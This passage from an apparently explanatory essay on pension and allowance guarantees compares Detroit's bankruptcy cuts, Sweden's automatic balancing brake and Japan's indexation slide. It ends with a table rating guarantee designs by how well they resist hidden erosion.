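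A guarantee that is too rigid to adjust can also fail outright. Michigan's constitution also protects public pensions, but after Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge ruled that they could be cut like other debts. Most of the city's general retirees lost 4.5 percent of their pensions and all future yearly increases. Without those increases, inflation will eventually reduce the value of their pensions by more than the 4.5 percent cut did.

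These arguments support being able to reduce a guarantee, which an allocator can do openly. They don't justify a long telephone queue, which saves money on whoever happens to give up first.

### Cutting by a published rule

Sweden and Japan have written the reductions into the rule itself. Sweden's main public pension rises each year with average incomes, less 1.6 percentage points, because the starting pension already includes that expected growth. A law that took effect in 2001 added an automatic brake. Each year the pension agency divides the system's assets, including expected contributions, by what it owes. If the result is below 1, the increase shrinks in proportion. With incomes up 3.5 percent and a ratio of 0.98, pensions change by

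> 1.035 × 0.98 ÷ 1.016 = 0.998

which is a cut of 0.2 percent. When the ratio recovers, pensions grow faster until they have caught up with the normal path, although pensioners don't get back the payments they missed.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the rule cut pensions by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. The cuts were visible, and politicians responded. Parliament changed how the system valued its reserve funds, which spread the cuts over more years, and the government lowered taxes on pensions. The rule was therefore less automatic than its designers had intended, but pensioners knew what they were losing and got something back.

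Under a rule adopted in 2004, Japan raises pensions by less than wages or prices to offset the shrinking number of workers and longer lives. In April 2025, prices had risen 2.7 percent and wages 2.3 percent, and pensions rose 1.9 percent. The rule can't reduce the payment itself, so when prices were flat or falling there was no increase to trim, and the government did not apply the adjustment until 2015. The delay made pensions more generous at first and left more to cut later.

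Japan's adjustment never reduces a pension in yen, so pensioners can miss the loss as easily as they would with any other below-inflation increase. But the government reviews the system every five years and publishes the expected loss. In 2024 it projected that if the economy grows as slowly as it has over the past thirty years, a typical couple's flat-rate basic pension will fall from 36 percent of average take-home pay to about 26 percent by 2057. People who have only the basic pension, including many who were self-employed or in irregular jobs, will lose the most.

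Both countries' cuts are open under the test for soft revocation, because a public decision came first and stated who would lose and roughly how much. Openness doesn't make the cuts fair. Japan's rule takes the same proportion from the poorest pensioners as from others, and some of the voters who will lose most in 2057 were not yet born in 2004. But opponents can point to the projection and campaign to change the rule, whereas holders of a frozen allowance usually have no such document.

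### The designs side by side

In the table, "closed" means the allocator can't use the channel without breaking the rule, "partly" means the design limits the loss or helps some holders, and "open" means the design offers no protection.

| Design | Prices | Friction | Delay | Quality | Relative decline | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of services | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Open | The allocator is the seller, or needs vary too much |
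| Price indexation | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open | The payer controls the index, or holders buy different things |
| Wage indexation | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open | Closed while wages keep up with average income | Automation shrinks the share of income that goes to wages |
| Indexation to output per person | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Recessions cut the payment, or the payer revises the figures |
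| Share of a public fund | Partly | Open | Open | Closed | Partly | Politicians set the payout each year |
| Personally owned capital | Partly | Closed once people own it | Mostly closed | Closed | Partly | Directors keep the profits, or new companies dilute the shares |
| Automatic payment | Open | Closed for people in the records | Partly | Open | Open | Missing people and wrongful recovery |
| Right to buy elsewhere | Open | Open | Closed where others sell | Partly | Open | No other seller, too low a price, or the holder has to pay first |
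| Independent statistics | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The allocator chooses which figure counts |
| Scheduled review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nobody acts on the review |
| Court applying a standard | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Holders can't sue, or the case takes years |
| Published reduction rule | Open, but announced | Open | Open | Open | Open, but announced | Politicians override it, or the poorest lose as much as the rest |
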